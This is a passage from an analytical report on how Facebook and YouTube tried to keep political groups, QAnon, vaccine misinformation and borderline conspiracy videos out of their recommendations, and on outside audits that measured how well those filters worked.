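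Facebook dismissed this as a study of "one hypothetical user", though it added that the study had helped it decide to remove QAnon. The objection has some force, because Carol was a new account with a handful of interests, which gave the system very little to work with. According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, the researchers also had her engage only with content that Facebook recommended. Real users ignore most suggestions, and their friends' posts fill part of the feed.

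But the researchers also ran a liberal account, Karen Jones, under the same rule of engaging only with recommended content. Within days Karen was seeing memes about "Moscow Mitch", a hostile nickname for the Republican senator Mitch McConnell. The memes were partisan, but they weren't about a child abuse conspiracy, so following the rule doesn't lead everybody to QAnon. The difference probably reflects what other followers of the same pages were reading, though with one account on each side, it could also be luck.

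Carol's account shows how close QAnon was to ordinary conservative pages in Facebook's system in 2019, but not how many real conservatives received the same suggestions or what they did with them.

### The QAnon bans and the new names

Facebook took more than a year to act on the finding. By the summer of 2020, an internal investigation had counted thousands of QAnon groups and pages with millions of members and followers, according to NBC News' *QAnon groups have millions of members on Facebook, documents show*. In August Facebook removed the groups whose members had discussed violence and stopped recommending the rest. In October it banned QAnon groups and pages altogether.

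An employee who left late that year criticised the delay in a farewell note quoted in Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*. The employee wrote that the company had known "for over a year" that its recommendations could quickly lead users to conspiracy groups, but had not acted until the situation was dire.

QAnon also grew through group invitations. An internal report in the same set of documents describes one member who sent more than 377,000 of them in under five months, or at least 2,500 a day. Before the 2020 election Facebook limited each user to 100 invitations a day, which would have held that member to about 15,000 over the same period. The company later lifted the limit because it was slowing the growth of groups. Even a perfect filter on recommendations would not have blocked invitations.

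QAnon's followers began changing their vocabulary before the full ban. In September 2020 the anonymous author known as Q told them to drop the name to avoid removal. Many had already moved to groups and hashtags about saving children, a slogan that genuine charities also used. Filtering for the name misses these groups, and filtering for the slogan also catches people who are simply worried about child abuse.

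Something similar happened with "Stop the Steal", the slogan of people who believed that Trump had won the 2020 election. Facebook banned the phrase after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *New data shows Facebook's groups problem goes way beyond “Stop the Steal”* (Gogarty, 2021) found that the ban seemed to apply only to that exact wording. In late January, Media Matters, the liberal advocacy group where Gogarty works, found 23 "Stop the Steal" groups still active, along with 129 others about supposed election fraud. By October, Facebook had removed just one of the 23.

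In October Media Matters counted more than 1,100 active groups that it considered dedicated to misinformation about the election or Covid-19. Facebook may never have recommended many of them. The count includes "Vaccine Talk: An Evidence Based Discussion Forum", a group with 75,000 members, which Media Matters included because of the misinformation it saw in general discussion groups. A filter would have to make the same difficult judgement about thousands of groups.

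### A promise to stop recommending politics

Before the 2020 election, Facebook chose a broader filter that avoided such judgements. Zuckerberg testified to Congress in October that the company had stopped recommending groups about politics or social issues. The company called the measure temporary, according to *Facebook quietly suspended political group recommendations ahead of the US presidential election*, a news report from that autumn. When asked about Lee's research, Zuckerberg said he was "not familiar with that specific study".

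Blocking all political groups ought to be easier than blocking extremist ones, since it's usually obvious that a politician's fan club is political. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, could check whether Facebook had done this. Its Citizen Browser project paid a panel of Facebook users across the United States to share data from their accounts automatically, including the groups Facebook suggested to them.

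The Markup published its first results in January 2021. Of the 100 groups that Facebook had recommended to the most panellists in December, 12 were political. Facebook kept recommending political groups in January, even after it repeated its promise on the 11th. It recommended them mostly to Trump voters. Five of the ten groups it suggested most often to those voters were political, compared with none of the top ten for Biden voters. Facebook recommended no political groups to the 115 panellists who had not voted.

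| Group | Members | Trump voters who received it | All panellists who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Far Side (comics) | not given | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| Tucker Carlson Fox News | 58,000 | 19.9% | 6.1% |
| Candace Owens For POTUS, 2024 | 58,000 | 19.1% | 6.5% |
| Kayleigh McEnany Fan Club | 432,000 | 18.5% | 7.0% |
| Patriot Room | 19,000 | 15.9% | 4.7% |

These figures look like the output of a system that corrects for popularity. Patriot Room had less than a twentieth as many members as the fan club for McEnany, Trump's press secretary, yet Facebook suggested it to almost as many Trump voters. About nine in ten of the panellists who got this suggestion had voted for Trump, although Trump voters made up only about a quarter of the panel. Facebook also wasn't just recommending groups that people's friends had joined. When it suggested a political group to a Trump voter, that person had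 a friend in the group only 1.4% of the time.

A political group isn't necessarily extremist, so the count of 12 measures whether Facebook kept its promise, not how much extremism it recommended. Some of the groups did contain extreme material. In one for supporters of Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, a post called for Georgia's governor to be hanged. The administrator of the Candace Owens group had posted an event called "#StormTheCapitol" a week before the attack. The panel also limits the findings, because it was older, whiter and better educated than the population and included only 508 Trump voters.

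### Why the filter leaked

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, demanded an explanation. On 27 January, before Facebook had given him one, Zuckerberg told investors the company would permanently stop recommending political groups. Rosen said it had also cancelled plans to resume recommending civic and health groups, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Election Law Blog.

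DiResta told Marketplace that she did not expect the permanent version to solve the problem. She said that plenty of political groups behave well, and that Facebook had already struggled to define "political" for its advertising rules. People would now have to search for such groups, and she was curious how much that would slow their growth.

In February Facebook wrote to Markey that "technical issues" had caused the failure. The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) describes a fuller explanation in Haugen's documents. A team at Facebook began looking into what it called "leakage" on the day the January investigation appeared, and the matter reached Zuckerberg. The team identified two faults.

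The first was a delay in updating suggestions. Facebook stored suggestions on its servers and on users' devices, and in some cases replaced them only every 24 to 48 hours, so a group that had just gone on the blocklist could still be suggested for a day or two.

The second was the definition of a political group. Facebook judged each group by its last seven days of content, so a group whose members went a week without posting about politics came off the list. The list was constantly "churning" as groups left and returned.

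The two faults made each other worse. If the members of a politician's fan club post nothing but holiday greetings from 20 to 26 December, the group comes off the list on the 27th and Facebook can suggest it again. If somebody then posts about the election on the 29th, the group goes back on the list, but some users still see the stored suggestion until the 31st.

This explanation is probably incomplete, and the documents attribute the problem only partly to the delay. The 58,000 members of a group called "Candace Owens For POTUS, 2024" very probably mentioned politics every week in December 2020, yet Facebook suggested the group to nearly a fifth of the panel's Trump voters. More likely, the company's software had failed to recognise some obviously political groups. Administrators could label their own groups as political, but they had done so for only one of the groups that The Markup identified.

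### One in a hundred, or one in three

The Markup checked again after Facebook promised to permanently stop recommending political groups. *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* covers 1 February to 1 June 2021, when the panel had 2,315 members. This time only one of the 100 most recommended groups was political, but just under a third of the panellists were recommended at least one group that supported a politician or party.

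Facebook replied that more than 75% of the groups The Markup had flagged were recommended to a single panellist. It added that even if all the flagged groups were mistakes, they made up just 0.2% of the groups recommended to the panel.

The 0.2% and the one third sound like rival accounts of the same filter, but they fit together almost exactly. Facebook recommended more than 460,000 groups to the panel over those four months, or about 200 for each member. If 0.2% of suggestions are political and they fall at random, the chance that a person with 200 suggestions sees at least one political group is

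1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

or one in three. The real pattern was not random, and some groups went to several people, so the close match is partly luck. The general point holds all the same. When a platform makes hundreds of suggestions to everyone, a tiny rate of error is enough to reach a large share of its users.

Which figure matters more depends on how much harm one suggestion can do. The 0.2% figure is a good result if suggesting a Bernie Sanders fan club does little damage, but it is less reassuring if a single suggestion can introduce somebody to a violent group. The Markup found that Facebook had suggested the "Northern New York militia" to the panel. This private group had 57 members and a description that promised a revolution. Facebook also suggested 15 groups with names like "Joe Biden Is Not My President" to 14 panellists. It had previously flagged two of these groups for troubling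 content.

The filter seems to have improved. The Markup classified the top 100 in much the same way both times, by reading each group's description, rules and posts, so the counts of 12 and 1 can be fairly compared. Some of the fall may have happened because fewer people were joining political groups in the spring than in the weeks after an election. The one-third figure has no January equivalent. The Markup produced it by searching group names for a list of politicians and parties, so it missed political groups with less obvious names.

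Most of the remaining errors involved small groups, as one would expect if Facebook had dealt with the large groups that reviewers and journalists could easily notice but was still missing obscure ones. A group with 57 members and four posts in a month has very little text for a classifier to analyse, but a ranking model can still recommend it based on who its members are.

### The same failure on vaccines

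Facebook had promised even earlier, in March 2019, to stop recommending groups that spread vaccine misinformation. In September 2020 it extended this to health groups in general, and in February 2021 it announced that it would remove false claims about vaccines from the platform.

The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Recommending Anti-Vaccine Groups. It Didn’t* covers November 2020 to May 2021 and uses a panel of 3,156 people. Facebook recommended 16 groups and pages filled with vaccine misinformation and 15 that urged people to defy mask rules. At least seven of the recommendations came after Facebook's February announcement, including one in late March for a group called "Covid-19 is a HOAX!", which had 81 members.

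These numbers are small for a panel of that size, and there is other evidence of improvement. In UBC Okanagan's *Interview with Renée DiResta*, DiResta says that Facebook began removing anti-vaccine groups from its recommendations at the end of 2019. This was about nine months after the company first promised to do so, but it was a real change from the situation she had described in 2018.

Facebook did much worse at keeping its broader promise on health groups. More than a third of the panel received a suggestion for a group with a health-related word in its name. These included support groups for surgery patients and a group on flushing the liver and gallbladder. Facebook said that its software removed groups that "post a significant amount of health or medical advice", but that it still allowed groups about fitness and wellness.

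That exception is understandable, but it left open the route that DiResta had described. The two largest anti-vaccine groups on The Markup's list, "Health Freedom Group" and "Holistic Lives", each had more than 65,000 members, and the activist Erin Elizabeth helped run both. She mixed posts about raw food with conspiracy theories about Bill Gates. She and the other administrators wrote "V" for vaccine and "Rona" for the coronavirus, and she once erased the word "vaccine" from a screenshot of a newspaper article before posting it. Facebook suggested the groups to panellists in December and January and deleted them in May.

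Facebook also suggested pages that nobody had used in years, such as "Southern California Proud Parents of Unvaccinated Children", whose last post was in April 2015. Facebook has not explained how it missed this page, whose name alone should have been enough to exclude it. If its health filter checked only recent posts, as its political filter did, it would have found nothing to flag.

### Meta's change of course in 2025

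In October 2021, the month Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta, a spokesperson told CBS News that the block on recommending political groups was still in place. Over the next few years Meta also reduced the amount of political content in its feeds. Kaplan, by then the company's head of global affairs, announced the reversal of that policy on 7 January 2025 in a post titled *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, which called the reduction a blunt approach. He wrote that Meta would again recommend political content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, based on signs that a particular user wanted it.

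He also announced that Meta would use automated detection mainly for illegal material and the most serious violations, such as terrorism. For lesser violations, it would wait for a user's report before acting. Meta would stop demoting most posts that might break the rules, and would require higher confidence scores from its classifiers before it demoted or removed anything else. Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals had been mistakes. The higher threshold should reduce that share but let more violations through.

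Kaplan's announcement covered posts in feeds and did not mention suggestions of groups to join, so it did not in itself end the 2021 promise. *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*, Meta's public description of how it chooses those suggestions, lists the likelihood that a user will join a group among the system's main predictions. One signal behind that prediction is how many groups the user has already joined.

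The changes may still affect which groups Facebook recommends. According to Rosen in 2020, Facebook stopped recommending groups that repeatedly shared posts that broke its rules or that fact-checkers had rated false. Meta has since ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, as Kaplan announced, so fact-checkers no longer supply it with new ratings there. Violations count against a group only if Meta detects them, and it now waits for someone to complain about the less serious ones. Few members of a private group of like-minded people are likely to do so.

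## YouTube's reduction of borderline recommendations

In January 2019 YouTube set out to filter videos that come close to breaking its rules from its recommendations, a much vaguer category than the political groups Facebook filtered. YouTube had used classifiers since 2011 to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations, but the new filter also required judging whether a video's claims were true.

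### What changed in 2019

On 25 January YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of borderline content and content that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake cures for serious illnesses, claims that the Earth is flat and plainly false accounts of events such as 9/11. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the content on the site.

The videos stayed on YouTube, where searches could still return them and the site could still recommend them to the channel's subscribers. The company called this a balance between free speech and its responsibility to users. People who search for a video or subscribe to its channel have shown some interest in it, whereas a recommendation can reach people who have shown none. As for deleting the videos, YouTube later argued that misinformation changes quickly and, unlike terrorism, often lacks a clear consensus.

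YouTube relies on outside evaluators to find borderline videos. Alexandra Veitch, a YouTube policy director, told US senators in *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2021) that these evaluators use the same public guidelines as the people who rate Google Search results. They consider whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. Each video they assess gets up to nine ratings, and some subjects require experts, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments.

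YouTube combines the evaluators' ratings of a video into a score for how likely it is to be borderline or harmful misinformation. The evaluators' consensus is used to train models, which process hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. YouTube demotes any video they classify as borderline. Using several ratings reduces the influence of any one careless or biased evaluator, but it can't correct a mistake in the guidelines they all follow. A separate classifier scores how authoritative a video is, and YouTube promotes videos that score highly on news and information topics.

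The filter started with a very small set of videos in the United States. During 2019 YouTube extended it to Britain, Ireland, South Africa and other English-language markets, then began work on bringing it to Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. By March 2021 it covered every market where the company operates, according to a YouTube guide to its recommendations.

### The 70% drop

YouTube said in June 2019 that the changes had halved the viewing of borderline content that came from recommendations. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that the company had made more than 30 changes since January, and that US watch time of this content from "non-subscribed recommendations" had fallen by an average of 70%.

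The 70 percent decline was in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube compared the average from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level when it first acted in January, but did not publish the number of hours in either period. Firstpost's *YouTube announces 70 percent decline in watch time of borderline content* pointed out that the company also hadn't explained what the changes were or how many videos it had recommended before and after them.

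The 70% drop excludes viewing by subscribers and viewing that began with a search or a link from another site. If Americans watched 100 hours of borderline video in January, 40 of them after non-subscribed recommendations, cutting those 40 hours by 70% would reduce total borderline viewing by 28%, or by less if some people found the videos another way.

YouTube can also count only the borderline videos it recognises. If its classifier identified 32 of those 40 hours and missed the other 8, a 70% cut in the identified part would leave 9.6 hours. Adding the 8 missed hours brings the total to 17.6, a fall of 56% from the original 40. If the missed videos replaced some of the identified ones in people's recommendations, the fall would be smaller still.

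In 2021 YouTube wrote that most views of borderline content came from sources other than non-subscribed recommendations. The first version of that sentence, which Techdirt's *The Whole YouTube Radicalizes People Story Doesn't Seem To Have Much Evidence* (2021) reproduces from a tweet by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, attributed most of the views to other platforms that link to YouTube. Either version implies that by then the filter applied to the smaller share of borderline viewing. Neither gives the shares before 2019, when recommendations may have accounted for much more.

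### An outside count

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) provides the best independent check, because its record of recommendations begins three months before the announcement. The researchers started with the 250 most subscribed English-language channels and repeatedly added the new channel YouTube recommended most, until they had 12,000. From these they kept a cluster of just over 1,100 news and information channels, including the BBC, CNN and Fox News.

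Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, the researchers' software took the latest video from each channel and collected the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, which gave them more than 8 million recommendations. The study therefore covers conspiracy videos that YouTube promoted widely, not obscure ones.

The researchers trained a classifier to identify conspiracy videos, using 542 clear examples and 568 other videos. The conspiracy videos mostly explained events as secret plots by powerful people, contradicted the scientific consensus, relied on supposedly privileged information and could not be disproved. The classifier analyses a video's transcript, its title and description, and its 200 top comments. The comments count for nearly two thirds of the final score, so the classifier relies heavily on how viewers talk.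 The word "they" was one of the strongest indicators of a conspiracy video.

The researchers then labelled another 340 videos by hand. Of the videos the classifier flagged, 78% were conspiracy videos (its precision), and it flagged 86% of the conspiracy videos in the sample (its recall). They had picked the 340 so that the classifier's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Real recommendations from news channels probably include a far larger share of low-scoring videos, and if even a small proportion of those were conspiracy videos, the classifier would miss many of them. It therefore probably missed more than 14% of conspiracy videos in practice. To allow for false alarms, the researchers weighted each flagged video by its probability of being a conspiracy video. They did not adjust for missed videos, so they regard their totals as conservative.

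Conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of recommendations in late 2018. From April 2019 their share declined steadily to a low of 3% at the start of June, about 70% below the peak. Faddoul and colleagues call YouTube's announcements mostly consistent with their own data.

The timing of YouTube's January baseline makes its reduction look larger, though, because conspiracy recommendations had boomed just before then. Some of the fall may have been a return to normal, but the study has only three months of data from before the announcement, which is too little to establish the normal level.

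### Counting by audience

Every recommendation counts equally towards the 3% figure. Faddoul and colleagues also weighted each recommendation by the number of views of the video it appeared beside. The weighted figure peaked at almost 6%, reached its low in May 2019 and then rose steadily. By February 2020 it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the measures.

The two measures can give different results. In a hypothetical set of 100 videos, 90 have 10,000 views each, 10 have a million each, and the filter works better on recommendations shown beside the less-viewed videos.

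| Share of recommendations that are conspiracy videos | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the 90 small videos | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| Beside the 10 large videos | 5% | 3% | 40% |
| All, counted equally | 9.5% | 2.1% | 78% |
| All, weighted by views | 5.4% | 2.9% | 46% |

The weighted measure is closer to what viewers encounter, and watch time should follow it more closely than the simple count. YouTube's 70% figure, from autumn 2019, and the 40% figure, from February 2020, can still both be right, because the weighted measure was rising in between. YouTube also measured viewing across the whole site, while Faddoul and colleagues measured suggestions beside news and information videos.

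The rebound came from different channels. Ten channels accounted for more than 20% of all conspiracy recommendations in the study before April 2019, and less than 0.5% afterwards. The share from five others (Fox News, Science Channel, London Real, The Nimitz Encounters and After Skool) rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues conclude that YouTube selected videos mostly by channel. They suspect that it had in effect whitelisted some large channels, most of which mixed legitimate videos with conspiracies.

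A study from Queensland University of Technology also suggests that YouTube made decisions about whole channels. It tracked a set of politically extreme channels that researchers call the Alternative Influence Network. Their share of recommendations in the study's sample fell from 7.8% in the first half of February 2019 to 0.4% in the two weeks after 15 February. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) cites this drop as evidence that the filter had a real effect.

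Faddoul and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the rebound, and only YouTube could say which is right. Video makers may have learned how to get round the filter, YouTube may have replaced manual decisions with less accurate automatic ones, or it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained.

Mistakes by the researchers' classifier may also have contributed. Buntain and colleagues found 28 videos from mainstream news channels among the 6,752 it had labelled as conspiracies. Most were about UFOs, and some were evidently false alarms, including one titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens". The number is small, but YouTube can recommend one popular news video many times, so a burst of ordinary UFO reporting could look like a return of conspiracy theories.

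### The conspiracies that remained

YouTube rarely recommended videos about flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three subjects it had named in January. It also rarely recommended videos denying the Sandy Hook school shooting. Faddoul and colleagues credit the company with filtering out claims that vaccines cause autism. They also found no recommendations of conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus by February 2020, although many existed.

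YouTube continued to recommend other theories. Many of the videos were about lost civilisations, secret contact with aliens or the claim that climate change is a hoax. A second group presented current events as biblical prophecy, and a third promoted QAnon and related political conspiracies. The FBI had warned in 2019 that some of these political theories would very likely motivate some domestic extremists to commit crimes, sometimes violent ones.

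Faddoul and colleagues take the contrast to mean that YouTube could detect whatever it chose to, so that what to demote was "a question of policy more than technology". The evidence for this is suggestive. The study reports that flat-earth recommendations were rare but not whether they had been more common before January 2019, so the filter may not be the reason. The coronavirus result could also reflect a classifier trained mostly on older theories, which could easily miss a new one. The conspiracy videos that remained in recommendations do not all show a failure by YouTube. A video claiming that aliens built the pyramids meets the researchers' definition of a conspiracy, but the company may never have considered it harmful enough to demote.

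YouTube's delay in acting on QAnon is harder to excuse. The company didn't ban content that used QAnon or Pizzagate to target people until October 2020, the same month Facebook banned QAnon groups and pages.

The study's main limitation is that its software used no logged-in viewing history. Every request came from an American address without an identifying cookie, so YouTube returned only its general suggestions, not those labelled "recommended for you". YouTube was much more likely to suggest a conspiracy video after another one, though this link weakened during 2019 roughly in line with the overall decline. People who already watched conspiracy videos would therefore have received more of them, and the study can't show whether their personal recommendations improved at the same rate. Later researchers tracked real viewers or gave automated accounts a viewing history, as Haroon, Wojcieszak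 and colleagues did in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*.

### Sharing on Twitter and Reddit

YouTube left borderline videos online, so people could still post links to them elsewhere. Buntain and colleagues examined 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions from the four months on either side of the announcement. They measured the share of YouTube links on each site that led to conspiracy videos Faddoul and colleagues had identified. The average share fell by 21% on Twitter and 41% on Reddit.

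A statistical model that projected the earlier trend forward also showed a growing decline after January. The change in recommendations is a plausible cause, because people can't share a video they never come across. But part of the decline may be due to how the videos were selected. If people share most videos soon after they appear, and YouTube recommended more conspiracy videos in late 2018, a list of recommended videos would include many that would have faded in popularity by spring anyway.

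Buntain and colleagues also tracked everything posted by 80 channels that specialised in conspiracies. Sharing of these channels' videos jumped on Reddit after the announcement, but the researchers found no clear effect on Twitter. The channels may have switched to milder videos that the filter didn't catch, or their followers may have shared more links to make up for the lost recommendations. The researchers couldn't test either explanation properly because YouTube doesn't disclose which videos it demotes.

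### The filter in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, YouTube's page about harmful content still described the filter as current policy. YouTube still cited the 2019 drop as its evidence and gave no current figure for borderline viewing. Its stated goal was to keep views of recommended borderline content among non-subscribers below 0.5%, though it warned that consumption might "go up and down".

In its 2021 post, the company made clear that the 0.5% is a share of all views on YouTube, so the goal would allow up to 50 recommended borderline views in every 10,000. Veitch reported that videos that broke the rules received 9 to 11 views in every 10,000 in the second quarter of 2022. The goal may not be difficult to meet. At the end of 2019 YouTube put all borderline viewing in the United States, from every source, at a fraction of 1% of what people watched, so the recommended part could already have been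 below 0.5%.

YouTube has also loosened the rules that borderline videos come close to breaking. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, describes training material that YouTube gave its moderators in December 2024. Moderators had previously removed public-interest videos if a quarter of the content broke the rules, but now they could leave them up if as much as half did. The "public interest" category covered discussion of elections, ideologies, race, gender, immigration and many other topics.

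One example in the training material was a video that wrongly claimed Covid vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube's staff decided to keep it because it discussed recent news and did not explicitly recommend against vaccination. A spokesperson said the company updates its exceptions to reflect new kinds of discussion and still aims to limit egregious harm. YouTube did not relax all of its moderation, and it removed 22% more videos for hate and abuse in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier.

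These exceptions apply to removal, but they also leave videos that moderators would once have deleted in the pool that YouTube can recommend. If the models classify such a video as borderline, YouTube demotes it, and the looser rule makes little difference to viewers unfamiliar with the channel. But if borderline means close to the current rules, relaxing them could also take some previously borderline videos out of the category. YouTube hasn't explained which of these happens. In December 2025 it added more detail about exceptions to its public guidelines, including those on hate speech and misinformation (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

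In September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that people banned under expired rules on Covid-19 and elections could return, according to Malay Mail's *YouTube lets banned creators back, ending Covid and US election blocks* (2025). CBS News names Dan Bongino, by then deputy director of the FBI, among the people banned under those rules. EMARKETER's *YouTube will reinstate accounts banned for Biden-era misinformation violations* reports that YouTube planned to begin with a small portion of the banned creators, and that Alphabet said the site would not empower outside fact-checkers. The filter still applies to the returning creators' borderline videos, but YouTube can recommend those videos to anyone who subscribes.

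In its letter, Alphabet accused the Biden administration of pressing it to remove pandemic videos that broke no rules. Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the committee, replied that 20 Alphabet employees had testified to no such coercion. He is a partisan critic, and some of the witnesses he quotes said only that they could not recall any. Still, the witnesses risked prosecution if they lied, while Alphabet's letter was unsworn.

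The political pressure continued in February 2026, when 16 states urged YouTube to treat conservative commentators fairly (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Urges YouTube to Stop Censoring Conservative Voices*, 2026). Even YouTube's reports to European regulators, who want platforms to limit these risks, have changed in tone. In *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, Bernard (2025) compared Google's 2025 report with the previous one and found that "misleading information" had replaced "misinformation" and that several passages on elections were missing. He cautions that an omission may only reflect editing.

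YouTube still bans some false claims. Its policy log records a new ban in October 2025 on claims that tobacco is harmless, and the company continues to remove claims that fraud decided certain past Brazilian elections. However, Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* describes a test of enforcement in which two fact-checking organisations reported more than 300 French and Spanish videos to YouTube and TikTok, and YouTube never replied.

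New material has also become much cheaper to make. Stan reported in *AI "news" channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (August 2026) that AI-generated channels were drawing huge audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states, and that YouTube was struggling to keep up. If YouTube still selects videos to demote mainly by channel, as it seemed to in 2019, it has to assess each new channel before it can demote its videos, and the people behind these channels can quickly start another.

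## Tests of YouTube recommendations under scripted viewing

The usual worry about YouTube's recommendations is that someone watches a mildly political video, picks a suggestion beside it, and several videos later is watching an extremist. Counts of borderline videos across YouTube don't show what happens to one viewer over time, and YouTube keeps its records of such viewing sequences private. Since 2019, several outside teams have imitated these sequences by controlling what a viewer watches and recording what YouTube recommends in response.

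### What a fixed viewing rule isolates

A viewing history reflects both YouTube's recommendations and the viewer's choices. Suppose YouTube always shows a viewer ten videos, one of them extreme, and the viewer always picks that one. The history will be entirely extreme, although only 10% of the recommendations are. If another viewer picks at random while YouTube raises the extreme share from 10% to 100%, that viewer will also end up watching only extreme videos, but because of the recommendations rather than their own choices. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, by the researchers behind one of the later tests, explains this difficulty.

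Scripted tests replace a viewer's choices with a fixed rule, such as always playing the first suggestion. Software watches videos according to the rule and saves everything YouTube recommends. If two accounts follow the same rule and differ only in what they watched beforehand, any consistent difference in their recommendations must come from that earlier viewing. Researchers call such accounts sock puppets and the test an algorithm audit, which *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes as querying a system repeatedly and drawing conclusions from its outputs.

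*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that scripted accounts often violate platforms' terms of service, and that accounts without a viewing history can't show the effects of personalisation.

### Commenters who moved to the alt-right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), the first large study, combined a crawl of recommendations with an analysis of real users' comments. The researchers sorted 281 channels into three communities. The 84 alt-right channels promoted white supremacist ideas and represented extreme content in the study. The 112 alt-lite channels denied being white supremacist but often entertained related ideas, such as the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white populations. The other 85 belonged to the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose group of academics and podcasters, including Jordan Peterson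 and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects such as race and sex differences. The researchers added 68 media channels, such as Vox and the Guardian, for comparison.

YouTube doesn't publish who watches a video, but anyone can see who comments on it, so the researchers collected 72 million comments from about 6 million users. They then looked for people who at first commented only on the milder channels and later on alt-right videos.

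In 2017, about 1.25 million people commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels. Of those the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12% commented on at least one alt-right video, compared with under 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. That 12% was a little over 60,000 people, about 5% of the original 1.25 million. Most of the others presumably left no more comments on any of the channels in the study.

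Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the two milder communities, while the media channels accounted for no more than 6%. Most people in the milder communities did not move to the alt-right, but those who did made up a large part of its commenters.

Comments don't show how these people reached the alt-right videos. They might have followed a recommendation, a search result or a link from another site. They might also have come across an alt-right speaker on a milder channel, since these YouTubers often appeared on each other's shows.

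Ribeiro and colleagues therefore collected recommendations separately, between May and July 2019. Their software visited YouTube from seven locations without logging in, and recorded more than 2 million suggested videos and about 14,000 channels suggested on channel pages. They then simulated visitors who started in one community and followed five recommendations, chosen at random but with more frequent ones more likely to be picked. The table gives the approximate chance of coming across another community within five steps.

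| Start and destination | Following suggested channels | Following suggested videos |
|---|---|---|
| Media to Intellectual Dark Web | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Media to alt-lite | just under 1% | 1.5% |
| Intellectual Dark Web to alt-lite | 25% | 7% |
| Alt-lite to alt-right | 4% | 0.05% |

Simulated visitors could move easily between the two milder communities. They could also reach the alt-right through suggested channels, but only one in 2,000 got there from the alt-lite through suggested videos. That figure is probably too high, because more than three quarters of the suggested videos came from outside the study's channels, and the researchers did not let the simulated visitors leave those channels.

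These recommendations can't explain the migration among commenters. The migration took place up to 2018, and the crawl began later, four months after YouTube announced its filter on borderline videos. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have promoted alt-right videos more widely in the past.

### What YouTube recommended to strangers

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, argued that commenters don't represent viewers. They noted that Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views but only about ten thousand comments, and that some people comment to provoke. Ribeiro's team had partly anticipated the objection about provocation by checking 900 random comments, of which only five criticised the video. The objection that few viewers comment is harder to answer, because keen commenters may be much more likely than ordinary viewers to explore related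 channels.

For their own test, Ledwich and Zaitsev covered 816 political channels, most with more than 10,000 subscribers. They and a volunteer labelled each channel by its politics, and their software collected YouTube's recommendations every day. To estimate how often people saw a recommendation from one video to another, they used a simple formula:

impressions from A to B = views of A × 10 × share of A's recommendations that lead to B

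The estimate counts 10 suggestions beside each video. If channel A has a million views, that makes 10 million recommendations, and if 3% of them lead to channel B, the estimate is 300,000 impressions. Adding up these estimates gave the flow in each direction between any two categories of channel.

Recommendations favoured large media organisations. Viewers of conspiracy channels received an estimated 5.5 million more recommendations for partisan right-wing channels than viewers of those channels received for conspiracy channels, and Fox News gained more than any other channel on the right. Independent left-wing channels also lost out. Channels that promoted conspiracy theories or white identity received almost no recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content.

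That conclusion goes further than the data, because the software had no viewing history. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, argued that the results describe only new and anonymous visitors. He pointed out that YouTube's engineers had published papers on how their system uses a person's viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev had thought it unlikely that YouTube would treat logged-in users very differently, though they also noticed that recommendations became more specific after each video they watched.

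*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an early version of the study by Haroon and colleagues, applies the same criticism to Ribeiro's crawl. A visitor without a viewing history never triggers the feedback loop between viewing and recommendations, so tests like this probably underestimate how often people reach extreme channels.

### Accounts that learned to like the far right

In early 2019, Whittaker, Looney and colleagues created three YouTube accounts for *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (2021) and subscribed each to the same 20 channels, ten far-right and ten apolitical. For the first week, the accounts only visited the homepage, twice a day. In the second week, one account watched seven far-right and three apolitical videos per visit, another watched three far-right and seven apolitical, and the third still watched nothing.

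The researchers judged individual videos instead of channels. A video counted as extreme only if it justified or glorified violence, or starkly dehumanised a group. Radical videos that did neither counted as fringe. Of the 1,443 recommendations they collected, 85 were extreme and 409 were fringe.

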